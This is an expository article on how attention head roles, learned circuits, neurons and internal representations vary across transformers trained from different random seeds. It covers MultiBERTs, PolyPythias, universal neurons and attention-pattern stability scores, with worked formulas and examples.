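# How attention head roles and learned circuits vary across random seeds

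## What a random seed changes and how two heads are compared

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. A transformer's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, start at random values, and training adjusts them in many small steps until the model predicts text well. The training text also reaches the model in a random order. Two transformers of the same design, trained on the same text with different random choices, usually score about the same, but their internal workings can differ. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a job that one head does in the first model may be done by a different head in the second, or by two heads. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what trained networks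 compute, retrain models with different random choices to learn how much of an explanation still holds for the retrained model.

### What the seed controls

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) describes a random seed as a number that starts off a pseudorandom number generator. The same seed always gives the same stream of numbers. A training program uses that stream to set the initial weights and shuffle the training text. If the program uses dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each step, the stream also determines which units are switched off. A run is one complete training from one seed, or the model it produces.

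The training code determines which of these choices a seed controls. In the experiments of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that handle images and text, the seed set the initial weights and the dropout but did not affect how the data was shuffled, so all three runs in a group used the same batches in the same order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained the open Pythia language models at five sizes, adding nine runs to the existing one at each size. Every new seed changes both the initial weights and the data. The training code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed changes where documents are cut and which ones are next to each other, as well as their order.

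If a head role appears in layer 3 of one run and layer 4 of another, and the runs differ in both starting weights and data, comparing them cannot show which difference moved the role. Separating the two effects requires varying one while holding the other fixed. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) did this for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a small task, by running every combination of a set of weight seeds and a set of data-order seeds. On the smaller datasets, scores varied widely across combinations, and some runs learned almost nothing.

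*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss, a measure of prediction error, varied when a model with 300 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) was trained from scratch. The standard deviation was 0.0076 across five models that differed only in initial weights, 0.0072 across five that differed only in data order, and 0.0082 across five that differed in both. If the two sources had contributed independently, changing both should have given about 0.0105. Estimates from five models are rough, so this gap could be chance, but it fits the idea that a small disturbance from any source is enough to produce most of the spread. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes cases where changing one random bit produced slightly more variation in a metric than using entirely new initial weights. It attributes this partly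 to the limited number of models, and says that training every combination of seeds, which would settle the question, would take a prohibitive amount of training.

All these figures concern scores. Heads may still take on different roles in two runs with the same loss, and a source of randomness that barely affects the loss could have a large effect on the heads. At least one set of runs could be used to test this. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used PolyPythia models of 160 million parameters in which only the weight seed or only the data seed varies, with three runs of each. They studied which training texts push a model towards its final weights, not head roles.

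### The attention head and two of its roles

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Let $X$ be the table of these vectors for a text of $n$ tokens, one row per token. In the notation of Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, head $i$ of a layer computes

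$$A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i(X) = A_i\,X\,W_{V,i}\,W_{O,i}.$$

The matrix $W_Q$ turns each token's vector into a query, and $W_K$ turns it into a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the head's internal vectors, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax converts each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. GPT-style models also block every score that points to a later token. In the resulting attention pattern $A_i$, the entry in row $s$, column $t$ is the share of token $s$'s attention that goes to token $t$. The other two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to.

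Take the sequence "blue cup seven blue cup". The table shows where two well-known types of head put their attention, in the ideal case.

| Position | Token | Previous-token head attends to | Induction head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | itself (the only choice) | no earlier match |
| 2 | cup | blue (1) | no earlier match |
| 3 | seven | cup (2) | no earlier match |
| 4 | blue | seven (3) | cup (2) |
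| 5 | cup | blue (4) | seven (3) |

A previous-token head, which some papers call a 1-back head, attends mainly to the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. At position 5 the current token is "cup", which last appeared at position 2, followed by "seven". The head copies "seven", which raises the probability that the model predicts it next. When there is no earlier match, the head must still attend to something because its attention weights sum to one, but that part of the pattern is weak evidence of its role.

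The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At position 2, the previous-token head adds information about the preceding token, "blue", to the residual stream. The induction head's query from the second "blue" matches that information, so the head attends to position 2 and copies "cup". The two heads form a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

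To find previous-token heads in practice, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, averages the weight that a head $h$ puts on the preceding token:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1).$$

A perfect previous-token head scores 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all permitted tokens would score 0.32 on the five tokens above and 0.14 on a sequence of twenty, so interpreting a score requires knowing the length of the text. Trott also tried dividing by the head's attention to the current token, but chose the plain average because it needs no choice of baseline. He cautions that an attention pattern shows where a head reads, which is necessary but not sufficient to establish that the head does a certain job in the model's predictions.

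### Why head numbers mean nothing across runs

Researchers identify attention heads by layer and number, but a head's number doesn't affect the layer's output, which is the sum of what its heads produce. For example, suppose a layer has two heads and a residual stream of only two numbers. At some position head 0, a previous-token head, outputs (2, 0), and head 1, an induction head, outputs (0, 3), so the layer adds (2, 3) to the stream. If the two heads exchange all four of their matrices, head 0 outputs (0, 3) and head 1 outputs (2, 0). The layer still adds (2, 3), so every later layer receives the same input and the model makes the same predictions. Li and Shen write out the general case, in which any reordering of any number of heads leaves the layer's function unchanged.

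Ordinary training also doesn't favour one numbering of the heads over another. The starting weights of all the heads in a layer come from the same random distribution, so chance determines which head ends up with a given role. Twelve heads can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways per layer. A finding about layer 5, head 1 in one model is therefore no evidence about layer 5, head 1 in a second run. Trott notes that the exceptions are a few designs that build an arrangement of the heads into the architecture.

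The order of layers matters because each layer reads what earlier layers have written. Swapping layers 2 and 3 would give both of them inputs they did not have in training, and the predictions would change. Similarly, an induction head has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head whose output it uses. It therefore makes sense to compare layer 3 of one run with layer 3 of another, but a role can appear in different layers across runs as long as the order within the circuit holds.

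Comparing the weights of two heads directly runs into further trouble. If every number in $W_Q$ doubles and every number in $W_K$ halves, all the scores stay the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix $M$, a head with $W_QM$ and $W_KM^{-\top}$ has the same attention pattern as the original, since the two changes cancel when the queries and keys multiply:

$$XW_QM\,(XW_KM^{-\top})^{\top} = XW_Q\,MM^{-1}\,W_K^{\top}X^{\top} = XW_Q\,(XW_K)^{\top}.$$

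The same trick works for $W_V$ and $W_O$. Some architectures, such as those with rotary position encodings, allow fewer such changes. Li and Shen also show that, once the normalisation steps are in a standard form, rotating the whole residual stream in every layer at once does not change the output. Two heads can therefore do the same thing with weights that look unrelated. Attention patterns avoid this problem because their rows and columns stand for tokens, and the tokens of a given text are the same in every run. For this reason, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares retrained models by their attention patterns.

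The number of heads that share a job can also vary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head can be rewritten as two heads with the same attention pattern, with the first contributing, say, 30 per cent of the original output and the second 70 per cent. A model with a spare head could thus use two heads to do what another model does with one, and one-to-one matching would leave one of the two without a partner.

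### Five ways in which two heads can correspond

If head numbers and raw weights can't be used to match heads across runs, we need another sense in which two heads are "the same." Trott distinguishes five such senses, following neuroscientists, who match cell types between animals by criteria such as function and wiring even though no two brains are identical.

Heads in models trained from different seeds can match in several ways. The minimal kind of match is in function, where both models contain a head that does the same job, wherever it sits. Trott thinks this is probably the only kind that two circuits strictly need to count as implementing the same function. Heads can also match in when they form, for example after about two billion tokens of training in both models. They can match in position, either in the same layer or at the same relative depth, such as halfway up the stack. They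 can match in their relations to other heads, as when an induction head follows a previous-token head in both models. Finally, heads with the same role can have weights of a similar shape or in a similar region of weight space. This is the hardest match to check, because some transformations change a head's weights without changing what it does, so a researcher has to align the two models before comparing their weights.

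Heads can agree on some of the five counts and not on others. In Trott's measurements on Pythia models, previous-token heads agreed across seeds much more closely in when they formed than in where they formed. He regards induction heads as a promising case for generalisation because earlier work reports agreement on every count except weight space. He argues that the other kinds of agreement add information beyond function. If the same function appears at different times in two models, that difference may be traceable to another difference between them, and agreement on several counts gives more confidence that the match is real.

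### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis holds that different models learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish a strong and a weak form. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles exist, but that each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Their experiments on small networks favoured the weak form.

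Neither form of universality can sensibly extend to head numbers, which are arbitrary by construction. Whether a result shows strong or weak universality also depends on what counts as the same circuit. If every run has an induction head but its layer varies, universality is strong when judged by function alone and weak when judged by position. Chughtai and colleagues could be precise because they had worked out the full family of circuits their networks could use. Nobody has such a list for a language model trained on ordinary text, so studies of those models have to say which kind of correspondence they measured.

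Whether universality is strong or weak matters for interpretability because a typical paper describes a circuit in one trained model. If strong universality held, one careful study would cover every model trained in a similar way. Under the weak form, researchers could know what family of circuits to expect but would still have to look inside each model. Bali and colleagues write that circuits are "rarely acid-tested" on other instances of the same architecture, though this is their judgement and not a count. In their example, a circuit found in a model trained on data about a disease might look like an account of how the disease works, yet fail to appear when someone trains the model again.

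There are two replies to this worry. First, someone who only wants to explain one deployed model doesn't need the result to generalise. Second, if automated tools become able to find the circuits of any new model quickly, repeating the search may take less work than predicting its outcome. Trott accepts the first reply, though he thinks most interpretability work aims at general claims. He answers the second by arguing that, even with a large collection of automatically mapped circuits, researchers would still need some account of which differences between them matter.

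Checking across seeds also takes a lot of computing power, and most developers release a single run. The PolyPythias stop at 410 million parameters because computing power was limited. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another team had trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds but had not released the intermediate checkpoints.

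## Outputs, neurons and representations across seeds

The simplest way to compare two runs is to give them the same inputs and look at their answers. Different answers show that the models differ internally, but not how. Many of these experiments use BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and each token can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Researchers usually fine-tune it for a particular task before testing it.

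### One BERT, fine-tuned a hundred times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. In this task, the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the classifier, a small output layer on top of BERT.

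On 9,815 further examples of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, a pair of models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples. All 100 were right about 6,526 examples, and all 100 were wrong about 526, some of which are arguably mislabelled in the dataset.

The models were then tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that mislead a model relying on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that uses it will wrongly conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. HANS is out-of-distribution for these models, meaning its examples differ systematically from the training data. When the shortcuts gave the right answer, every model scored at least 93 per cent. The table shows scores on pairs where the second sentence used only words from the first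 but did not follow from it. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| A prepositional phrase intervenes | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| A relative clause intervenes | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
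| Passive sentence | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The seed made almost no difference to performance on passive sentences, which every model got wrong, but it greatly affected performance on the other four types. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different weight settings fit the training data equally well, so small random choices decide which one a model reaches. They consider this explanation likely but did not test it.

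All 100 models started with identical attention heads. Fine-tuning updates all of BERT, so the heads may have diverged, but any differences in their roles must have arisen during three passes through the MNLI data. A complete list of head roles in the pretrained model would therefore not have been enough to predict which models could handle a swapped subject and object.

Because these models share a starting point, their weights can also be compared directly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 models by mode connectivity. Two models are connected if there is a path between their weights along which the loss does not rise much. The groups were essentially the same as those found by sorting the models by their scores on the word-sharing examples. One group used syntax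 and did relatively well, while the other treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words and failed badly. If two BERTs had been trained from scratch, a rise in loss between them would be harder to interpret, since different head numbering alone could cause it.

### How much of a spread in scores is noise

Two equally good models can score differently on a test because they make mistakes on different examples and real test sets are small. With unlimited test examples, their scores would converge.

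*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences between runs. BERT-Base and BERT-Large were each fine-tuned 1,000 times on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of BERT-Base's test error across runs was 0.80 percentage points, but would have been an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. For BERT-Large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences between runs therefore account for about 7 per cent of the variance in test error for BERT-Base and about 86 per cent for BERT-Large.

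Picking a good seed for BERT-Base had almost no benefit. The 15 per cent of runs that scored highest on one set of examples scored only 0.09 points above average on another.

By the same reasoning, chance could explain most of the narrow range of MNLI scores in McCoy and colleagues' experiment. If 100 equally accurate models disagreed on about 7 per cent of 9,815 examples, noise alone would spread their scores over roughly 0.9 points, and the observed range was 1.2 points. Noise could not produce the spread in accuracy from 0 to 66 per cent on examples with swapped subjects and objects.

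### Twenty-five BERTs trained from scratch

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the models would vary even more if someone repeated BERT's original training as well. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) made it possible to check. The team trained 25 12-layer BERT-Base models on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, varying the initial weights and the order of the training data. Each run took two million steps, about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. For five of the runs, the team also released 28 snapshots taken during training.

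On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. It beat all of them on a duplicate-question task and did worse than all of them on a reading test. Sellam and colleagues had changed some training settings, including the number of steps, so seeds alone don't explain these two gaps.

Each of the 25 models was fine-tuned five times per task. This allows comparisons between models that differ only in fine-tuning and between models that also differ in their original training. The table gives the average share of examples on which two models gave the same answer.

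| Test | Same original training (%) | Different original training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 97.1 | 95.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 95.0 | 94.1 |
| Sentence implication (MNLI) | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| Sentence implication, small dataset (RTE) | 74.3 | 73.0 |
| HANS, all examples | 92.2 | 88.1 |
| HANS, only where shortcuts fail | 88.3 | 81.9 |

An agreement of 90.1 per cent on MNLI is high. These models are right about 84 per cent of the time, so two of them would agree on only about 72 per cent of the examples if their mistakes were unrelated. Even models that share no training therefore find largely the same examples difficult.

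Repeating pretraining as well as fine-tuning increases disagreement between models, as McCoy and colleagues expected. Disagreement rises from 6.4 to 9.9 per cent on MNLI, and from 11.7 to 18.1 per cent on the HANS examples where shortcuts fail. In both cases, changing only the fine-tuning seed already produced about two-thirds of the disagreement. Chance had assigned every head its role afresh in the from-scratch models, but this seems to have added only a moderate amount of disagreement. Accuracy on the same HANS examples could vary by nearly 20 points depending on which of the 25 pretrained models a researcher started from.

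### The Multi-Bootstrap

An average score over 25 runs and a limited test set is uncertain because other seeds or other test examples would give a different average. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap procedure to account for both sources of uncertainty. It estimates $\theta$, the average performance that the training recipe would reach over all possible seeds and test examples. The starting estimate $\hat\theta$ is the plain average over the $n_s$ runs and $n_x$ examples at hand.

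1. Make a table of predictions with one row per test example and one column per run.
2. Draw $n_x$ rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all. Draw $n_s$ columns in the same way.
3. Score each drawn run on the drawn examples, and average the scores to get $\hat\theta^*$:

$$\hat\theta^{*}=\frac{1}{n_s\,n_x}\sum_{s^{*}}\;\sum_{(x^{*},\,y^{*})}\ell\bigl(y^{*},\,f_{s^{*}}(x^{*})\bigr)$$

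4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions.

Here $\ell$ is the score on one example, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer and $f_s$ the model from seed $s$. The stars mark the randomly drawn runs and examples, and the sums run over all of them. Sellam and colleagues prove that, with enough runs and examples, the spread of $\hat\theta^*$ around $\hat\theta$ approximates the spread of $\hat\theta$ around the true value $\theta$.

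Suppose three runs answer four questions. Run A gets the first, second and fourth right, run B the first and fourth, and run C all four. Their scores are 0.75, 0.5 and 1, so $\hat\theta$ is 0.75. One random draw might pick questions 2, 2, 3 and 4, and runs A, C and C. On those questions run A scores 0.75 and run C, counted twice, scores 1, so $\hat\theta^*$ is about 0.92. Another draw might give about 0.6. The width of the distribution over many draws measures the uncertainty in the 0.75.

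If each run has several fine-tuned versions, the researcher first averages over them. To test whether a change to a model helps, the researcher applies it to every run and uses the same draws for the original and changed versions. The p-value is the share of draws in which the change made performance worse. If the two groups of models come from separate training runs, the researcher draws seeds independently for each group but uses the same test examples for both.

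Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in systems that identify whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how strongly a system's choices for 60 occupations correlated with the actual gender balance of those jobs. Accuracy barely varied between the 25 models, at 62.6 per cent with a spread of 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Further training on text with swapped pronouns lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

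They also trained 25 new models on the pronoun-swapped text from the beginning. The average fell further, from 0.26 to 0.19, but the p-value was 0.132 when both seeds and occupations were resampled, so this could easily be chance. Resampling only seeds and keeping the 60 occupations fixed gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only occupations gave 0.053. Leaving out either source of uncertainty would have made the result look much more certain. The same risk arises when a researcher measures a head's behaviour on a fixed set of prompts and treats differences between seeds as the only uncertainty.

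### PolyPythias: stable scores, changing answers

The PolyPythias extend this kind of comparison to GPT-style models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size. Each run trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, an English text collection of about 300 billion tokens, and produced 154 snapshots. Van der Wal and colleagues tested the snapshots on multiple-choice questions and gender bias, measured how well simple classifiers could read linguistic information from the models' internal vectors, and tracked statistics of the weights.

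Accuracy varied little between models of the same size trained with different seeds. However, no model did better than guessing on four of the eight question sets, so we can't infer anything about what the models learned from their similar accuracy on those four.

To see whether models chose the same answers, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the original one using Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for agreement by luck:

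$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent of them.

On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs ($\kappa$) peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Accuracy mostly rose as agreement fell. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak is an artefact of all the models starting with the same wrong answers. At the end of training, two runs with nearly the same score could still choose different answers to a sizeable share of the questions.

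For the internal vectors, the researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict properties such as a word's part of speech or a text's topic. The probes improved along similar curves across seeds, beginning around step 1,000 and mostly levelling off by step 10,000, so each run came to hold about the same amount of readable linguistic information at about the same time. The researchers also measured the angle between the directions the probes used in consecutive snapshots of the same run. Similar angle curves in two runs show that their representations were changing at similar speeds, but not that the two runs stored the information in the same directions.

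Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were more than two standard deviations from the average accuracy for their size. They were also the only runs with sudden spikes in the training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues used 14 statistics of the weights to assign each snapshot to one of five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order, at similar training steps for most sizes. At 160 million parameters, for instance, all ten runs made the first change at step 2,000. The two outliers skipped one of the usual changes and later returned to an earlier state.

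The outliers departed from the usual path well before their scores dropped, which might serve as an early warning, but predicting a run's final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. The weight statistics explained 99 per cent of the variation in final scores at 410 million parameters, 41 per cent at 70 million and only 3 per cent at 160 million. The 99 per cent figure comes from ten runs, two of them extreme, so it may mostly reflect how well the statistics separate failed runs from normal ones.

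A study of head roles that uses the 410-million-parameter models should report seeds 3 and 4 separately, since a role may be missing from one of them because training failed. None of the forty runs at the other four sizes met the criterion for an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues did not look for particular heads, but they note that step 1,000 is close to when induction heads formed in earlier work.

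### Neurons that reappear in every run

Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron reads the residual stream at one token position and produces a single number, its activation, which determines how strongly it writes a fixed vector back into the stream. Neurons, like heads, are numbered arbitrarily, so finding a neuron's counterpart in another run requires a search. This search is easier than for heads because each neuron produces only one number per token.

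Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five runs of GPT-2 medium (a to e) trained on the same data from different initial weights. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and correlated each neuron in run a with every neuron in the other four runs, keeping only its best match in each of the four.

Since GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, even an unremarkable neuron will have a fairly good best match somewhere. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline. They mixed the activations of each layer with a random matrix, which keeps roughly the same information in the layer but destroys the identity of single neurons, and searched for the best match again. The score of neuron $i$ is the difference, averaged over the other four runs:

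$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\bigl(r_{i,m}-\bar r_{i,m}\bigr)$$

In this formula $r_{i,m}$ is the highest correlation between neuron $i$ and any actual neuron in run $m$, and $\bar r_{i,m}$ is the highest between neuron $i$ and any of that run's mixed neurons. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. With a baseline of 0.30, a neuron whose average best match is 0.85 would pass, since the difference is 0.55, but one whose average best match is 0.70 would fail, since the difference is 0.40. Many people would still call two neurons with a correlation of 0.70 similar, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled reason for choosing 0.5.

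Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or about 1.3 per cent, counted as universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" suggests, as one possible explanation, that universal neurons become rarer in larger models. But Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium, so size alone does not explain the pattern. A neuron's best matches in the other four runs were usually about equally good and tended to be at a similar depth.

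Most of the universal neurons have functions that are easy to describe. The most common type responds to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, some neurons respond to the letter and, more weakly, to words beginning with it. Others respond to position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. In the later layers, many universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a group of possible next words. In all five GPT-2 medium runs, neurons that raise these probabilities became more common after the middle layers, but neurons that lower them were more common near the final layer.

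One group of neurons responds to a property of the previous token, such as whether it contains a comma. A neuron reads only its own position, so an attention head must first move that information there. Since these neurons have counterparts in all five runs, each run presumably has at least one head that copies information from the previous token. We can't tell from the neurons which head does this, or whether several do.

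Some neurons can also switch attention heads off. GPT-2's heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the text, where it usually contributes very little to the output. In run a, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that makes a head in layer 5 attend more to this token. When they removed the neuron's influence, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. They demonstrated this in detail only for run a, so it is unclear whether the same neurons and heads pair up in other seeds. If they do not, two heads with the same role in different seeds could be active in different circumstances.

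A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), traced such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 small runs, using snapshots at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. Universal neurons tended to persist from one snapshot to the next, especially in the deeper layers, and ablating them markedly changed the models' loss and predictions. Because the first snapshot comes well into training, the comparison cannot show exactly when universal neurons first appear.

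The 95 to 99 per cent of neurons that are not universal may still hold information found in other runs. Several neurons together can encode what a single neuron encodes in another run, and a search that matches single neurons will miss this. Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that the single neuron is the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

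### Mapping one run's representations onto another's

To allow for information that is spread across many neurons, a researcher can compare whole layers. The method is to feed the same text to two models, collect the vector that each produces for every token, and look for a rule that turns one model's vectors into the other's. With a linear rule, this means finding the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert H_A W - H_B\rVert^2,$$

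where each row of $H_A$ and $H_B$ holds the two models' vectors for the same token. The researcher then checks the rule on text that played no part in choosing $W$. If the predictions are good, the two layers hold much the same information even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

The significance of a good fit between two models' layers depends on how flexible the mapping is. A mapping that only permits rotations leaves all distances between vectors unchanged, so a good fit is strong evidence that the two layers have the same structure. A general matrix can also stretch some directions and shrink others. A neural network can do much more and will find some correspondence between layers that are organised quite differently. The direction of the mapping also matters. If model A's vectors contain everything in model B's and more, mapping from A to B will work but mapping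 back will not.

In *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023), Ren, Guo and colleagues proposed that the representation spaces of two retrained BERTs correspond one to one, so that each vector in one space has exactly one partner in the other. To find this mapping, they trained an invertible neural network, whose output always determines its input. They reported that it aligned the models better than standard methods such as canonical correlation analysis, which looks for matching linear directions. This suggests that part of the relation between retrained BERTs is not linear. An invertible network can bend and stretch the space, but it cannot discard information.

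A related test, called stitching, translates the output of model A's early layers and feeds it into model B's later layers. If the combined model performs well, B's later layers can use what A's early layers produced. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes a strict version, with no translation, for pairs of McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERTs. Skipping the translation makes sense only because those models started from the same weights. Models trained from scratch need a learned translation. Gurnee and colleagues review earlier similarity and stitching studies, mostly on image models, and describe their conclusions as mixed: some found very low similarity between retrained networks, while others joined two networks with a linear layer and lost little performance.

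Two runs can have representations that map perfectly onto each other and still produce them with different circuits. Suppose a previous-token head in layer 1 of run A adds (4, 0) to the residual stream at some position. In run B, a head in layer 2 adds (0, 1) and another in layer 3 adds (0, 3), which together carry the same information. Ignoring everything else in the stream, run A holds (4, 0) and run B holds (0, 4) after layer 3. Swapping the two numbers maps one exactly onto the other, and if the later layers differ by the same swap, the models give identical outputs on every input. However, ablating the layer 1 head in run A removes the whole signal, while ablating the layer 2 head in run B removes only a quarter of it.

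Comparing the models after every layer would reveal this difference, because only run A has the signal after layer 1. But if two heads in layer 1 of run B each produced part of the signal instead, the residual streams would match after every layer, and only comparing the heads themselves would distinguish the two circuits.

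## Matching attention patterns between retrained GPT-style models

Bali and colleagues match heads across training runs by their attention patterns, pairing each head with the one in another run that spreads its attention most similarly over the same texts. Head numbers can't be used for this because a layer's heads can swap places without changing the layer's output. Trott had earlier followed single heads across Pythia seeds, but only for attention to the previous token. The newer method gives every head a score, whatever its role.

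### The models

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combine 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, neurons or no neurons, and one of two optimisers, Adam or AdamW. An optimiser is the rule that updates a model's weights based on its errors on each batch of text. They trained each of these configurations 50 times from different starting weights, on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two configurations, one for each optimiser, copy GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and use 9 billion tokens from another web collection. Each has only 5 runs, so the results for these deepest models use four comparisons per head, against 49 for the others.

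The models and training batches are small. An 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer has about 25 million weights in its heads and neurons. Each training step used five sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, or about 5,000 tokens in total, while the PolyPythias used roughly 2 million per step. Smaller batches make each step noisier, which might push runs further apart. Bali and colleagues varied no training setting except the optimiser, so their results can't show whether batch size had this effect.

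Every model received the same 100 prompts, written by ChatGPT, so that the runs could be compared. Each prompt is an unfinished passage of 15 to 80 tokens, such as the start of a diary entry, a recipe or a piece of code.

### The stability score

The calculation starts with one run chosen as the anchor. Let $A_i^{a}$ be the attention pattern of head $i$ in the anchor run and $A_j^{m}$ the pattern of head $j$ in the same layer of another run $m$.

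1. For each prompt $p$, compute the cosine similarity of the two patterns. This multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the two tables:

$$C_{ij}^{m}(p)=\frac{\sum_{s,t}A_i^{a}(s,t)\,A_j^{m}(s,t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}A_i^{a}(s,t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}A_j^{m}(s,t)^2}}$$

2. Average over all the prompts in the set $P$:

$$\bar C_{ij}^{m}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}C_{ij}^{m}(p)$$

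3. Keep only the best match among the heads of that layer:

$$B_i^{m}=\max_{j}\,\bar C_{ij}^{m}$$

4. Average the best matches over the $M$ other runs:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}B_i^{m}$$

The stability of a layer, $S_l$, is the average of $S_i$ over its heads. Attention weights are never negative, so every score lies between 0 and 1, and identical patterns score 1.

This example uses the prompt "blue cup seven" to compare one anchor head with two candidate heads, X and Y, from another run. Each cell lists the shares of attention that go to "blue", "cup" and "seven".

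| Reading from | Anchor head | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| cup | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| seven | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 |

The anchor head and X both lean towards the previous token, while Y always attends to the first token. For X, the products add up to 2.18, and the squares add up to 2.48 for the anchor head and 2.02 for X, so the similarity is $2.18/\sqrt{2.48\times2.02}=0.97$. For Y it is $2.00/\sqrt{2.48\times3}=0.73$. Suppose a second prompt gives 0.93 for X and 0.75 for Y. The averages are then 0.95 and 0.74, and step 3 keeps the higher one, 0.95. If the best matches in two further runs are 0.85 and 0.90, the anchor head's stability is 0.90.

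### The dip in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with neurons and 8 heads per layer, trained with the Adam optimiser, stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Nearly every head in layer 1 therefore closely matched a head in every other run, while heads in layer 5 often had only a rough match.

Bali and colleagues call the difference between a model's most stable and least stable layers the stability gap, and here it is about 0.30. The gap widened with depth and was largest in the 8-layer and 12-layer models. The least stable layer came after the most stable one in nearly all configurations, except in some of the 2-layer models, which have no middle layers. In the 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network.

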